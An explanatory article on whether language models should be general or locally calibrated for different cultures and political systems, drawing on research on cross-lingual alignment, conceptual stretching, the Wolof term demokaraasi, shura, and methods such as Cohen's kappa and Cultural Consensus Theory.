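# General versus locally calibrated language models across cultures and political systems

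## The trade-off and the terms needed to state it

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Most countries do not build their own leading models, so one model usually serves people who live under different laws and use political words differently.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) uses a pair of questions to separate two things that developers want from a multilingual model. The first is that it carries what it learned in English over into other languages. If someone asks what share of the human body is water, the answer is about 60% for a lean adult man, and it should be the same in Korean as in English. The second is cultural localization, which means giving the answer that fits the user's cultural setting when the right answer differs between settings. The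 number to call in an emergency, for example, is 112 in much of Europe, 911 in much of the Americas and, for the police in Botswana, 999. A model that replies "911" to a question in Greek has carried over an answer from English when it should have localized it.

In *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, Zaghouani (2026) describes a broader version of the difficulty as a trade-off between generality and local calibration. Generality is the range of languages, countries and tasks that one model has to handle. Local calibration means fitting a model to the meanings, institutions and norms of one place. Zaghouani argues that a highly specialised model may match local political concepts better but lose portability, meaning that it performs worse in another setting unless someone adapts it. A globally general model risks flattening, where its output loses distinctions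 that matter to people in a given culture. Zaghouani concludes that whoever deploys a system should document where it lies between these two ends and what recalibration it needs before it is used elsewhere. Recalibration is any adjustment that makes a transferred model fit its new setting, from a changed threshold to new labels and training.

Both halves of the claim are hedged in the original, and Zaghouani describes the paper as mainly conceptual, with no full test on a deployed system. The halves are also logically separate. Even if fitting a model to Senegal made it worse in Peru, a model for both countries would not necessarily be worse in Senegal. A weak model can do badly both locally and elsewhere, which leaves room to improve both. Establishing a strict trade-off would require showing that, among the models somebody could actually build with the available data and money, those that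 do better locally do worse elsewhere. This is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ from task to task.

Some deployments aim for a middle position. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot in Estonia that keeps the company's global model and adds local curricula and teaching methods for students. The company's rule is that localization may affect language or tone but cannot change "the substance or balance of facts presented". This rule is easy to apply to the example of water in the body. In the emergency number example, the answer has to change between countries even though the facts stay the same, because each number is correct for its own country.

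Zaghouani argues that leaving a general model unadapted is not a neutral choice, because a system that learned mainly from dominant-language sources brings their categories with it. If that is right, a deployer is choosing between a documented adaptation and an undocumented default.

### Three levels of adaptation

Zaghouani divides adaptation into translation, discourse and ontology levels. Swiss politics is a convenient case because voters comment on the same questions in German, French and Italian.

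A system adapts at the translation level when it translates a German-speaking voter's comment on cantonal powers into Italian without changing what the comment asserts. The discourse level concerns local conventions of genre and rhetoric. A commenter may oppose a proposal with a rhetorical question or by hedging, and these habits vary between the Swiss language communities. A model that takes the rhetorical question as sincere will get the commenter's position wrong, even if it translates the words well.

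Here, "ontology" means the set of categories into which a system sorts the world. Ontology-level alignment is agreement between a model's categories and those used by people in a given setting, including where the categories of two settings do not match. In Zaghouani's example, "cantonal autonomy" carries different institutional weight in German-speaking and French-speaking debate. A system that treats both uses as the same idea of federalism loses this difference, even when the translation and tone are right. Treating two concepts as equivalent when they are not is called concept collapse, which is one form of flattening.

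Zaghouani judges that language models commonly translate well and can sometimes imitate local discourse, but are far less reliable with ontology, because training text rarely spells out how one society's concepts map onto another's. This explanation is plausible, though the paper contains no measurement of it. The advantage Zaghouani expects from specialised models is in ontology-level alignment, so fluent translation is weak evidence that a general model handles another society's concepts reliably.

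### Two senses of "calibration"

The word "calibration" has a second, older meaning in machine learning, and Zaghouani uses both. A model is statistically calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

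In an invented case, a model labels 100 German and 100 Italian comments, each with 90% confidence, and gets 90 of the German ones and 70 of the Italian ones right. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 10 percentage points over all 200 comments, but zero for the German ones and 20 points for the Italian ones. Zaghouani has this kind of failure in mind when asking whether a model's confidence is suitably lower for Italian, which has less training data.

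Statistical calibration does not guarantee local calibration. People decide which answers count as right, so if annotators in one country wrote the labels, a model can be perfectly calibrated against those labels while its categories make little sense to people in another. A model can also use the right local categories and be far too confident. Advice to "recalibrate" a model before using it in a new place is therefore ambiguous, and a deployer who adjusts only the confidence scores leaves the categories unchanged.

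### When one answer is right everywhere

The water and emergency number examples belong to a larger classification. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages and sorts them by how the answer depends on a region. The questions come largely from school, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries.

| Type of knowledge | What it covers | Examples | Should the answer be uniform? |
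|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Answers that no regional context affects | Pure mathematics, physical laws, the share of water in the body | Yes |
| Region-conditional | One question with different correct answers in different regions | Speed limits, voting ages, the emergency number | No |
| Region-anchored | Widely documented facts about one region | Major historical events, internationally known figures | Yes |
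| Region-embedded | Facts about one region that mainly local sources record | Folk practices, vernacular cuisine, local historical figures | Yes |

Giving every user the same answer is wrong only for region-conditional knowledge. The name of a traditional instrument, for example, doesn't depend on where the user is. Region-embedded knowledge is hard because the fact may be missing from a model's training data, and the leading commercial models were on average 14.5 percentage points less accurate on it than on region-anchored knowledge. A model can therefore fail a country in two ways. It can give a foreign answer to a question that has a local one, in which case it needs to work out where the user is. Or it can lack the local fact, in which case information about the user won't help.

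The boundaries between the categories are less sharp than they look in the table. A language model assigned the labels, and human annotators chose the same label for 76% of a sample. To separate region-anchored from region-embedded knowledge, annotators asked whether major English-language reference works reliably document the fact, so part of the accuracy gap results from the definition.

The region-conditional type also mixes cases that seem to me​​​​​​​ — rather, that on reflection seem — unlike each other.

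Speed limits differ between France and Germany, but people in France don't dispute what Germany's limits are. Romanou and colleagues also count disputed events and religious or political positions as questions whose correct answer depends on the region, because the accepted answer varies with national curricula and institutions. But people on each side of such a dispute usually think the other side's answer is wrong everywhere, so saying that the correct answer depends on the region means disagreeing with both sides.

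### Where cultural defaults enter a model

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning trains it further on example requests with good answers. In preference training, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and the model is trained to give answers like the preferred ones more often. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training". Prompting comes last and changes nothing inside the model. A prompt is the text that a user or a deploying company supplies with each request.

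A default can first enter through the choice of text, since web text over-represents Western, English-speaking populations. Later training stages contain less cultural material of any kind. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. About 65% of the samples from a multilingual pretraining corpus had cultural content, compared with 12% in a fine-tuning set, 18% in a preference set and under 1% in a set for training reasoning. Mathematics accounts for much of the drop, making up about 42% of the tagged fine-tuning samples and nearly 90% of the reasoning ones. But the share also falls within the humanities and arts, from 88% in pretraining to 49% in fine-tuning. These figures are rough because human annotators agreed only weakly about what counts as cultural, and the tagger saw only the prompts for the later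 stages.

A small amount of opinion in the later data can still have a large effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They trained three models on mixtures in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models overshot the mixture. When 70% of the training answers followed one group, more than 70% of the model's partisan answers did. The overshoot was weaker when training ended with a form of reinforcement learning than when it ended with preference training. All the groups were American, so applying the result to national cultures is an inference, but it suggests how a modest surplus of one country's views in the data could become a larger one in the answers.

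*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) asked seven models, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in incidents such as the shooting down of an aircraft. Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral. Post-training moved the three Western-made models against China and three of the four Chinese-made models towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. With only seven models, though, the six-to-one split in how post-training moved them could be chance (p = 0.125 in their test), and they acknowledge that a pretrained model may have leanings that a forced choice does not reveal.

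Other work suggests that pretraining has more lasting effects. Preference training often relies on a reward model, which scores answers and is built on a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and reports a difference in values that, in one set-up, remained after training on more than 630,000 preference judgements. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) follows one model, Olmo-3-7B, through its released stages. The paper's overall measure of bias rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 51.5% after the last stage, while the component it classes as deep stayed near its pretrained level. A developer who changes the fine-tuning data for a new country therefore still inherits any values or biases that remain from pretraining.

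Naming the country seems to be the most effective step at the prompting stage, and it is also the simplest. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a country label shifted the answers of all three models towards collectivist values by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations, although the American baseline inflates or obscures some of that comparison. The additional effect of the user's language varied by model.

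### Language and country as stand-ins for culture

Users often do not name their country, which leaves the language of the question as the only clue. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, where clinical norms and resources differ considerably. Language is still the default signal because it is always available and other context usually is not. The same paper calls language the dominant proxy for culture in multilingual research. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 375 papers and concluded that builders of cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on established social science frameworks.

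*CULEMO* (2025), which tests how well models understand emotional reactions in different countries, shows how much is missed when language is used as a proxy for country. Naming the country, instead of only implying it through the language, raised GPT-4's accuracy by 1 point in Spanish and 21 points in Hindi. The models tested are now old, but language is an ambiguous signal of country for any model. Adding languages to the training data does not solve the problem either. Sahu and colleagues found that more languages brought in more places, but the share of cultural content stopped rising.

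Country is a better label for some purposes, and exactly right for a few, such as voting ages, which are set by national law. It is less reliable for values. A country can stand in for a culture only if its residents resemble one another and differ from their neighbours. There are reasons to expect this, since schools, media and political institutions tend to be national. But when Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) examined 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's framework for measuring work-related values, in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, they found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries. They acknowledge that questionnaires of this kind have known weaknesses, but the finding leaves little reason to treat a national average as a description of the citizens. Some borders never matched cultures. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two adjoining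 colonies for administrative convenience.

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) adds that language labels tend to favour a standard variety, and that tests of culture stay fixed as culture changes. It proposes localization as a more tractable goal than cultural competence. A developer who took that advice would specify the users and the task that a model serves in Nigeria, without claiming that the model understands Nigerian culture.

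## Why political and cultural concepts do not carry over intact

A researcher studying forest planting in Senegal worked for months before she discovered that the farmers' word for forest also covered high grass and bushes. For them, planting forest meant mainly planting grass. The researcher and the farmers had thought they understood each other because the rough translation was good enough for conversation. Doorenspleet (1999) tells the story in *Boekbespreking van: Democracy in Translation*, a review of a book on how Senegalese people talk about democracy.

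Concept collapse can happen without a language model. Political scientists encountered it when they began comparing large numbers of countries, and the claim that a general model must lose something draws on their explanation of it.

### Covering more cases by requiring less

Political scientists were using a vocabulary that grew out of Western experience to describe a growing number of states. There were about 80 in 1946, and by 1970 Giovanni Sartori expected 150 before long. In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970), he argued that his colleagues made the old terms fit mainly by letting them become vague, which he called conceptual stretching.

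Sartori's analysis uses two terms from logic. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of properties something must have for the word to apply. "Civil service", for instance, applies to people who do administrative work for a modern state. Dropping the requirement of a modern state gives the wider term "administration", which keeps some association with bureaucracy. Dropping that association as well gives "staff", which a researcher can use even for a society with no formal government. Sartori pictures such terms as rungs on a ladder of abstraction. The bottom rung, a description of French state employees, includes many properties and applies to one country.

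A category's intension is the list of properties it requires, and its extension is everything that has all of them, so adding a property to the list can remove things from the extension but never add any. A researcher who wants a category defined this way to cover more countries has to delete requirements, and then learns less about a country from the fact that it belongs. Deleting a requirement does not always add countries, because some requirements exclude nothing. If every country in a study has a constitution, deleting "has a constitution" shortens the list but adds no countries.

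Climbing the ladder this way loses detail but keeps the remaining properties precise. A researcher who stretches a concept instead applies the same word to new cases and lets its requirements become vague. Sartori thought even a general concept should exclude something. His example of stretching is "group" in the group theory of politics, whose users never specified what would not count as a group.

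Elections may legitimise a despot in one country and remove a government in another. A researcher who has only the category "elections" for both sees one institution with puzzlingly different effects. Most of the puzzle is resolved if the category requires real alternatives, candidates who are free to compete, and an honest count, because this excludes the despot's elections.

### Categories whose members share no single property

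Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, accept Sartori's ladder as a benchmark but question the assumption that every member of a category has all the defining properties. Ludwig Wittgenstein had pointed out that the members of a family can resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. Collier and Mahon imagine a researcher who applies Sartori's rule to such a category, with six cases that each lack a different one of six properties. The researcher adds the cases one at a time and deletes the property that each new case lacks, so no properties remain after the sixth case.

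| Case added | Properties it has | Properties common to all cases so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| D | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 |
| E | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 |
| F | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | None |

By the sixth case, no property is common to all the cases and the definition is empty, although any two cases share four properties. Requiring members to have at least five of the six properties would have kept the definition usable. This category is broader than the one case A suggested and less informative, since an observer no longer knows which property a member may lack, but that is a small loss compared with having no definition at all. How much information a broader category loses therefore depends on how it is defined.

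Collier and Mahon treat democracy as a radial category, one with a best example at its centre and partial variants around it. In their illustrative definition, the full case has effective political participation, limits on state power, and relatively equal social and economic outcomes. "Liberal democracy" has the first two, and "popular democracy" has the first and third. Scholars can describe a country that has competitive elections but lacks many other democratic institutions as an "electoral democracy". This variant requires fewer attributes than the full case and so covers more countries, in line with Sartori's rule, but readers can tell from the adjective not to expect the full case. The label also leads to recurring disputes over whether such countries are "truly" democratic.

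Researchers have also kept a broad category and changed what counts as evidence for it from country to country. Collier and Mahon cite a comparison of political participation in the United States and four other countries by Nie, Powell and Prewitt. Joining a party meant roughly the same thing in the other four countries but something different in the United States, so for Americans the researchers looked at work in election campaigns instead. A language model that kept general categories but adjusted the evidence for each country would avoid much of the trade-off, if it could identify which country a text came from.

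### Demokaraasi

Wolof speakers in Senegal took the word *demokaraasi* from the French *démocratie*, and their country has held elections since the mid-nineteenth century, so the word is a good candidate for a political term that translates one-to-one. Schaffer (1998) did fieldwork to find out what they mean by it. According to Doorenspleet, he held twenty open-ended interviews with government and opposition leaders and more than a hundred with the wider population, most of whom did not speak French. He asked, for example, whether Senegal had *demokaraasi* and whether any country had none.

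Senegalese respondents associated demokaraasi with elections, voting and rival parties, much as a French speaker would, but also with consensus, solidarity and fairness. One reasoned that "There is demokaraasi in Senegal because everybody agrees". Several compared demokaraasi to a mother of twins, alluding to a proverb that she should lie on her back so that both infants have an equal chance to nurse. In *Democracy (and Science) in Translation* (Garškaitė 2020), Schaffer explains the comparison to mean that a government which distributes things fairly has demokaraasi, however it reached its decisions. Many Senegalese saw voting less as a way to choose leaders than as a way to maintain community ties that they might need in a crisis. They also thought it legitimate to vote in return for grain silos or irrigation.

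A villager might complain in Wolof that there is no demokaraasi because the government gave the next village a well and gave theirs nothing. Translated as "there is no democracy here", this sounds like a complaint about elections. A model that sorts public comments might group it with reports of ballot fraud, and a ministry that read the summary would then respond to an accusation nobody had made. Praise is just as easy to misread. A villager who praises the country's demokaraasi may mean that people get fair shares and don't quarrel, which is possible even under a ruling party that has never lost an election. Translating demokaraasi as "democracy" keeps the meaning the two words share but replaces the rest with an English meaning.

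Schaffer compares many American scholars to people who call the Senegalese bad at chess when they are really playing checkers. Doorenspleet objects that the American and Senegalese concepts of democracy overlap heavily, and that anyone who studies a single case in depth will find differences. Schaffer also compares the views of ordinary Senegalese with the definitions of political scientists such as Robert Dahl, which makes the comparison uneven. People in developed countries might also mention economic welfare if asked.

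This is a good objection to the idea that demokaraasi is uniquely Senegalese, but it does not solve the translation problem. If ordinary English speakers also have fairness in mind, a model that equates democracy with electoral procedure will misinterpret them too. The academic definition has also changed. Schaffer, citing work by Ido Oren, told Garškaitė that many American scholars in the 1930s spoke of democracy in terms of equality and fairness, and that electoral definitions came in with the Cold War. A century of English training text therefore probably contains both meanings.

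### Shura and deliberation

The Arabic word *shura*, usually translated as "consultation", is a harder case because the people who use it disagree about what it requires. Zaghouani contrasts it with "deliberation" in Western democratic theory, where the legitimacy of decisions rests on inclusive public discussion in which people exchange reasons. According to Zaghouani, shura involves religious and communal authority in a way that deliberation does not.

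The religious authority for shūrā comes from the Qur'an. The Islamic Human Rights Commission (IHRC) quotes two verses. One instructs the Prophet to consult people and then, when he has decided, to trust in God. The other describes believers who conduct their affairs by mutual consultation. *"Shūrā" as an Elective Institution* (Crone 2001) describes the usual meaning of the term as consultation between someone in authority and his subordinates, and occasionally among peers who share power.

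Sources on the first caliphs also use the word for a way of choosing a ruler. In the standard account, the dying caliph Umar named six men and told them to pick his successor from among themselves. Crone concludes that the purpose was to get contenders for power to agree without a civil war. Nobody was trying to collect a representative range of opinions. In some accounts, Umar also ordered that any member who held out against the majority be killed, though Crone finds these instructions somewhat implausible.

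Modern writers gave the word shura another use. MERIP's *Islamist Notions of Democracy* (1993), a study of mainstream Sunni Arab authors, found that they present it as the functional equivalent of parliamentary rule. Most want an elected council whose majority decisions bind the ruler. But in the system they imagine, experts judge what is right by Islamic standards, and there is little room for parties that press competing interests.

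| Concept | Who takes part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shura as consultation | Somebody in authority and his subordinates, or peers who share power | Reaching a decision on matters of government |
| Shura as election | The contenders for power | Agreeing on a ruler |
| Shura in much modern Islamist writing | An elected council that includes specialists in Islamic law and other fields | Judging what is right and serves the common good |
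| Deliberation in democratic theory | The public, as inclusively as possible | Making decisions legitimate through public reasons |

Suppose somebody writes that the president must return to shura. The writer may want an elected council that can overrule the president, or may only want the president to listen to more advisers. The translation "The president must return to deliberation" leaves out who calls the meeting, who attends and whether the outcome is binding. It also suggests an open public discussion, which the writer may not want.

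Muslim authors disagree on these points. Khan, who doubts that shura and democracy are the same kind of institution, describes shura as non-binding and initiated by a leader, with no clear rule about whom the leader consults. Most of the authors in MERIP's study consider it binding. *Islamic Shura, Democracy, and Online Fatwas* (2011) examined religious rulings on four websites and found that the muftis all defended shura but disagreed about how central it was and what followed from it. *Shūrà and Democracy* points out that some people endorse shura and reject democracy.

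Local calibration does not settle this disagreement, because a developer who fits a model to Egypt still has to decide which understanding of shura it should learn. A single "local" definition would hide the disagreement among Egyptians themselves.

### Different rankings and different options

Two people may agree about what an elected parliament and a council of religious experts are but prefer different ones. This is a difference of values. People differ in ontology when they recognise different options. For example, one person counts fair distribution as a kind of demokaraasi, while another considers it unrelated.

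In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) argue that research on bias in language models has concentrated on values and neglected ontology. They use a picture of a tree to illustrate the difference. They class the choice of landscape and the way the leaves are drawn under values, because these are matters of selection and emphasis. Ontology covers what a tree is, including whether its roots are part of it, or the fungi through which it exchanges nutrients with other trees. When they told GPT-4o that they were from Iran and asked for a picture of a tree, the style changed, but the picture still showed an isolated trunk with no visible roots.

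Whether people differ in their priorities or in what they mean by a word affects what a developer can repair. Preference training can make one kind of answer more common. But if none of the available answers treats fair distribution as part of demokaraasi, an annotator who thinks it belongs there cannot choose it. Haghighi and colleagues raise the same concern about the limited options that evaluators see. In practice, the two kinds of difference are hard to tell apart. A Senegalese respondent who ranks fair distribution above elections on a questionnaire may be expressing a priority or a different understanding of the word.

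To look for ontological defaults in text, Haghighi and colleagues put 14 questions to four chatbots: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard. They asked what ontology is, what assumptions lay behind the chatbots' own answers and training data, what a human is, and which ontologies would reject that definition of a human. GPT-4 and Bard described humans from several angles, including biology and culture, but all of these answers started from the human as a separate biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only when explicitly told to consider non-Western ontologies, and all four chatbots offered alternatives to their first answers only when prompted.

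The chatbots also described the alternatives in uneven detail. They tended to list Western schools of thought by name and to group others under headings such as "Indigenous ontologies", though Bard and GPT-4 both mentioned Asase Yaa, the earth mother of Akan cosmology in West Africa. Haghighi and colleagues conclude that diverse views can be present in the training data but remain mostly hidden in the answers, so more diverse data alone may not be enough.

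This was a small qualitative exercise. The researchers developed the questions in conversation with GPT-3.5, asked each chatbot each question once, and interpreted the answers themselves. They did not try to measure how often anything happens, and all four systems are now old. A chatbot's description of its own training data is also poor evidence about that data. The more useful observation is that the same system gave one account by default and another on request, so a model may be able to use concepts that never appear in its default answers.

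### Must a general model lose local distinctions?

The argument for the trade-off is that a general model needs categories that work in every setting it serves, and broader categories carry less content, so it loses local distinctions.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the task. It holds for a classifier that sorts comments from thirty countries into one set of labels, because the labels are meant to make the countries comparable. Sartori likewise wanted categories that would let scholars test a generalisation against as many countries as possible. A chatbot that answers a farmer in Senegal does not need to compare the farmer's demokaraasi with anything. If its training text includes both that word and "democracy", the chatbot can use them differently, as a bilingual person does.

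One practical argument for the premise is that Wolof text is scarce and English text is plentiful, so a model trained on both may learn the Wolof word largely through the related English word. This is plausible and close to Zaghouani's explanation of concept collapse. But the cause would then be the data mixture and training method, which developers can change. Experiments are needed to determine whether training for consistency across languages deletes local knowledge or only suppresses it.

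The second premise is sound if "less" can mean "slightly less". For categories with a fixed list of requirements, it follows from the definitions. Collier and Mahon's six cases show that a careful choice of rule can keep the loss small. The premise also describes only one of the faults people complain about. Climbing Sartori's ladder produces a term like "staff", which is thin but true of every case. A model that takes demokaraasi to mean competitive elections applies a detailed concept in the wrong place. This fault, concept collapse, comes from treating one setting's category as universal, and broadening the category could even cure it. Zaghouani compares it to Sartori's stretching, and it does fit Collier and Mahon's description of stretching as the distortion that occurs when a concept doesn't fit new cases.

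The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. A general model may need some shared categories, but it need not be limited to them. Sartori's rule constrains each category separately, and a model can contain many categories. It could represent "ways of making collective decisions" at the most abstract level and several kinds of shura at more specific levels, and use whichever level a task requires.

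The main objection to the trade-off is that one model can hold several local concepts and choose between them by context. Nie, Powell and Prewitt did this by hand when they used campaign work instead of party membership for the United States. The chatbots in Haghighi and colleagues' exercise showed a crude version of the same ability when they produced other accounts of a human on request. If the objection is right, the argument for the trade-off shows only that a model restricted to one broad category per concept will lose local distinctions.

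### When context is missing or misleading

Choosing a concept by context is only as reliable as the model's identification of the context. In a hypothetical case, a general model interprets 95% of political comments correctly when it picks the right local concept and 40% when it picks a foreign one. A locally adapted model is weaker overall but always uses the local concept, and it interprets 90% correctly. If the general model picks the right concept with probability p, its accuracy is 95p + 40(1 − p) per cent. It matches the local model when p is about 0.91. When p is 0.7, its accuracy falls to 78.5%, even though it has learned the local concept well.

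When the only clue to what a user means is the language of the question, a model is likely to use the meaning most common in its training data, even though many users will mean something else. A chatbot can ask what the user means or give both readings, and Zaghouani recommends that systems show alternative mappings, express uncertainty or decline to force an equivalence. This makes answers longer, and a GPT-4 response in Haghighi and colleagues' exercise suggested that stating the ontology behind every answer might complicate things for the public. A classifier that must return a single label cannot ask or give both readings, and it can express uncertainty only if its designers add a label for unclear cases.

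A wrong guess can do more harm than a vague answer. A model that has learned about demokaraasi and the mother of twins might assume that every Wolof speaker means fairness, even one who is complaining about a rigged election. Schaffer's respondents used the word for both elections and fairness, so knowing that someone speaks Wolof is not enough to tell which they mean. Adapting a model to Senegal does not prevent this mistake, because the model still has to choose between the same two senses. Local adaptation helps only when knowing the country is enough to determine the meaning.

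When a task involves two settings at once, even perfect information about context is not enough. Suppose a ministry wants to know how many comments, in Wolof and in French, complain about a lack of democracy. If it counts only complaints about elections, it leaves out a villager's complaint about not having a well. If it counts everything that people call *demokaraasi* or *démocratie*, the total mixes two kinds of grievance. Under Sartori's procedure, the ministry would count both under a broader heading, such as complaints about how the government decides or distributes things, and keep separate counts for elections and fair shares below it. The broader heading is less specific, but the separate counts preserve the distinction.

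## How ontology-level alignment is measured

Ordinary accuracy tests rarely show whether a model distinguishes *demokaraasi* from electoral democracy. A model can merge the two and still label most political comments correctly, because few comments depend on the difference. Zaghouani criticizes XTREME, a benchmark of general language tasks in many languages, on these grounds, because a system can score well on it while merging distinct political concepts.

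Researchers have tried to measure alignment more directly by asking experts which concepts match, looking for consensus in survey answers, studying which countries a model treats as alike, and measuring how close together a model stores words from different languages. Only the expert judgements assess whether categories match. The other methods measure related properties, and a model can do well on them even when its categories are wrong.

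### Expert judgements of concept pairs

Zaghouani proposes an evaluation matrix, a table that lists what to test in a political language system, what failure looks like and how to measure it. One sign of failure in ontology alignment is false equivalence, where a system treats different concepts as the same. To measure alignment, Zaghouani recommends that experts map concepts between settings and resolve their disagreements. Evaluators then report how much the experts agreed and sort the model's errors by type.

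Two experts on Senegalese and French politics judge 100 pairs of concepts, each with one Wolof term and one French term. Each expert calls 60 pairs equivalent and 40 different, and they give the same verdict on 80. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. If both had handed out their verdicts at random in these proportions, they would both have said "equivalent" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both "different" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), which makes 52%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the experts achieved:

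κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

These figures imply that the experts agreed on 50 equivalent pairs and 30 different ones, and disputed 20. Suppose they discuss the disputed pairs and settle ten each way, so the final key has 60 equivalent pairs and 40 different ones. If a model equates 26 of the 40 different pairs, its false-equivalence rate is 65%. But the experts initially disputed ten of those 40 pairs. If the model equated all ten, its rate on the 30 undisputed pairs is 53% (16 of 30). If it equated none of the ten, the rate is 87% (26 of 30). Evaluators should therefore report the rate on undisputed pairs separately.

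A model could reach a false-equivalence rate of zero by declaring every pair different, so evaluators also need to know how many equivalent pairs it wrongly calls different. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can make competent experts look unreliable when most of the pairs in a test are obvious matches. For example, if two experts each call 90 of 100 pairs equivalent and agree on 80, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11.

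The larger problem is that few political concepts suit a yes-or-no verdict. Zaghouani notes that they often overlap partially. An expert might reasonably equate *demokaraasi* with democracy in a complaint about ballot fraud but not in one about a well. Showing the experts whole sentences would help, and it would also make the test harder to pass by reciting definitions. The chatbots that Haghighi and colleagues questioned could describe other accounts of what a human being is when asked, but did not use them by default. A model might likewise explain the difference between two concepts and still ignore it when sorting comments.

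Zaghouani also suggests giving the model definitions of the concepts where available. Comparing results with and without them would help distinguish a model that lacks local knowledge from one that cannot apply it. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) reports such a comparison on a benchmark of reasoning about cultural differences. Without supplied knowledge, the best average accuracy was 41%, by GPT-4o on Chinese. Supplying knowledge helped larger models, such as the 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, more than smaller ones. The models are now dated, and the benchmark covers cultural differences in general rather than political concepts.

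Experts are expensive, so developers may use another language model to grade answers instead. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared the grades of five AI judges with those of human experts. All five differed more from the experts on cultural tasks, where developers most need expert judgment, than on linguistic ones. Grok 4.3's grades were off by an average of 15.4 percentage points on cultural tasks and 10.6 on linguistic ones. Qwen Plus had the smallest difference between the two types of task, with averages of 13.3 and 11.5.

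### Cultural Consensus Theory

An anthropologist giving a questionnaire in an unfamiliar community doesn't know the locally correct answers or who knows them best. Cultural Consensus Theory, which Romney and colleagues set out in 1986, estimates both from the pattern of agreement among respondents. If a community shares one set of answers, people who know those answers well will often agree with each other, while the rest will agree with others mostly by luck.

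In the simplest version, the questions are yes-or-no. Each person knows the shared answer with probability D, called their competence, and otherwise guesses at random. Two people with competences D₁ and D₂ will, on average, give the same answer to a fraction (1 + D₁D₂)/2 of the questions. Doubling that fraction and subtracting 1 gives the product D₁D₂.

Suppose Awa and Binta match on 86% of questions, Awa and Cheikh on 72.5%, and Binta and Cheikh on 70%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Awa's competence is the square root of 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40, which is 0.9, so Binta's is 0.8 and Cheikh's is 0.5. The anthropologist can estimate the right answers without an answer key by giving Awa's answers the most weight.

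This method works only if there is one shared set of answers. To check, researchers make a table of how much each pair of people agrees and calculate its eigenvalues, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up the table. By convention, a first eigenvalue more than three times the second indicates one shared culture. A lower ratio suggests that the group has split or has no consensus. Questions that nearly repeat each other can also create strong patterns. *A random matrix perspective of cultural structure* (2018) addresses the problem of distinguishing real groups from redundant questions, and compares the eigenvalues of real cultural data with those of randomised data.

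*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applies the theory to language models using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The paper covers ten countries and twelve subject areas. Ten models answered the survey under six different prompts that named the target country, giving 60 sets of answers for each country. The paper compares the models with the human respondents on two measures. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer, rounded to the nearest option, equals the human one. The difference in variance explained compares the strength of the two consensuses by dividing the first eigenvalue by the sum of all eigenvalues for each group, then subtracting the human figure from the models' figure. A positive result means that the models agree with one another more than people do.

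| Subject | Matching answers, diverse countries | Matching answers, homogeneous countries | Difference in strength, diverse | Difference in strength, homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Political culture and regimes | 24% | 49% | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.31 |

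On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the majority answer but overstated how widely people share it. On science and technology, the models' answers agreed with one another but usually differed from the human consensus. On happiness in the more homogeneous countries, their answers neither matched the human ones nor showed a comparable level of agreement. The result for political culture is the most relevant to Zaghouani's claim. In the diverse countries, which included Malaysia, Peru and the United States, the models' consensus was stronger than the human one but matched it on only about a quarter of the questions.

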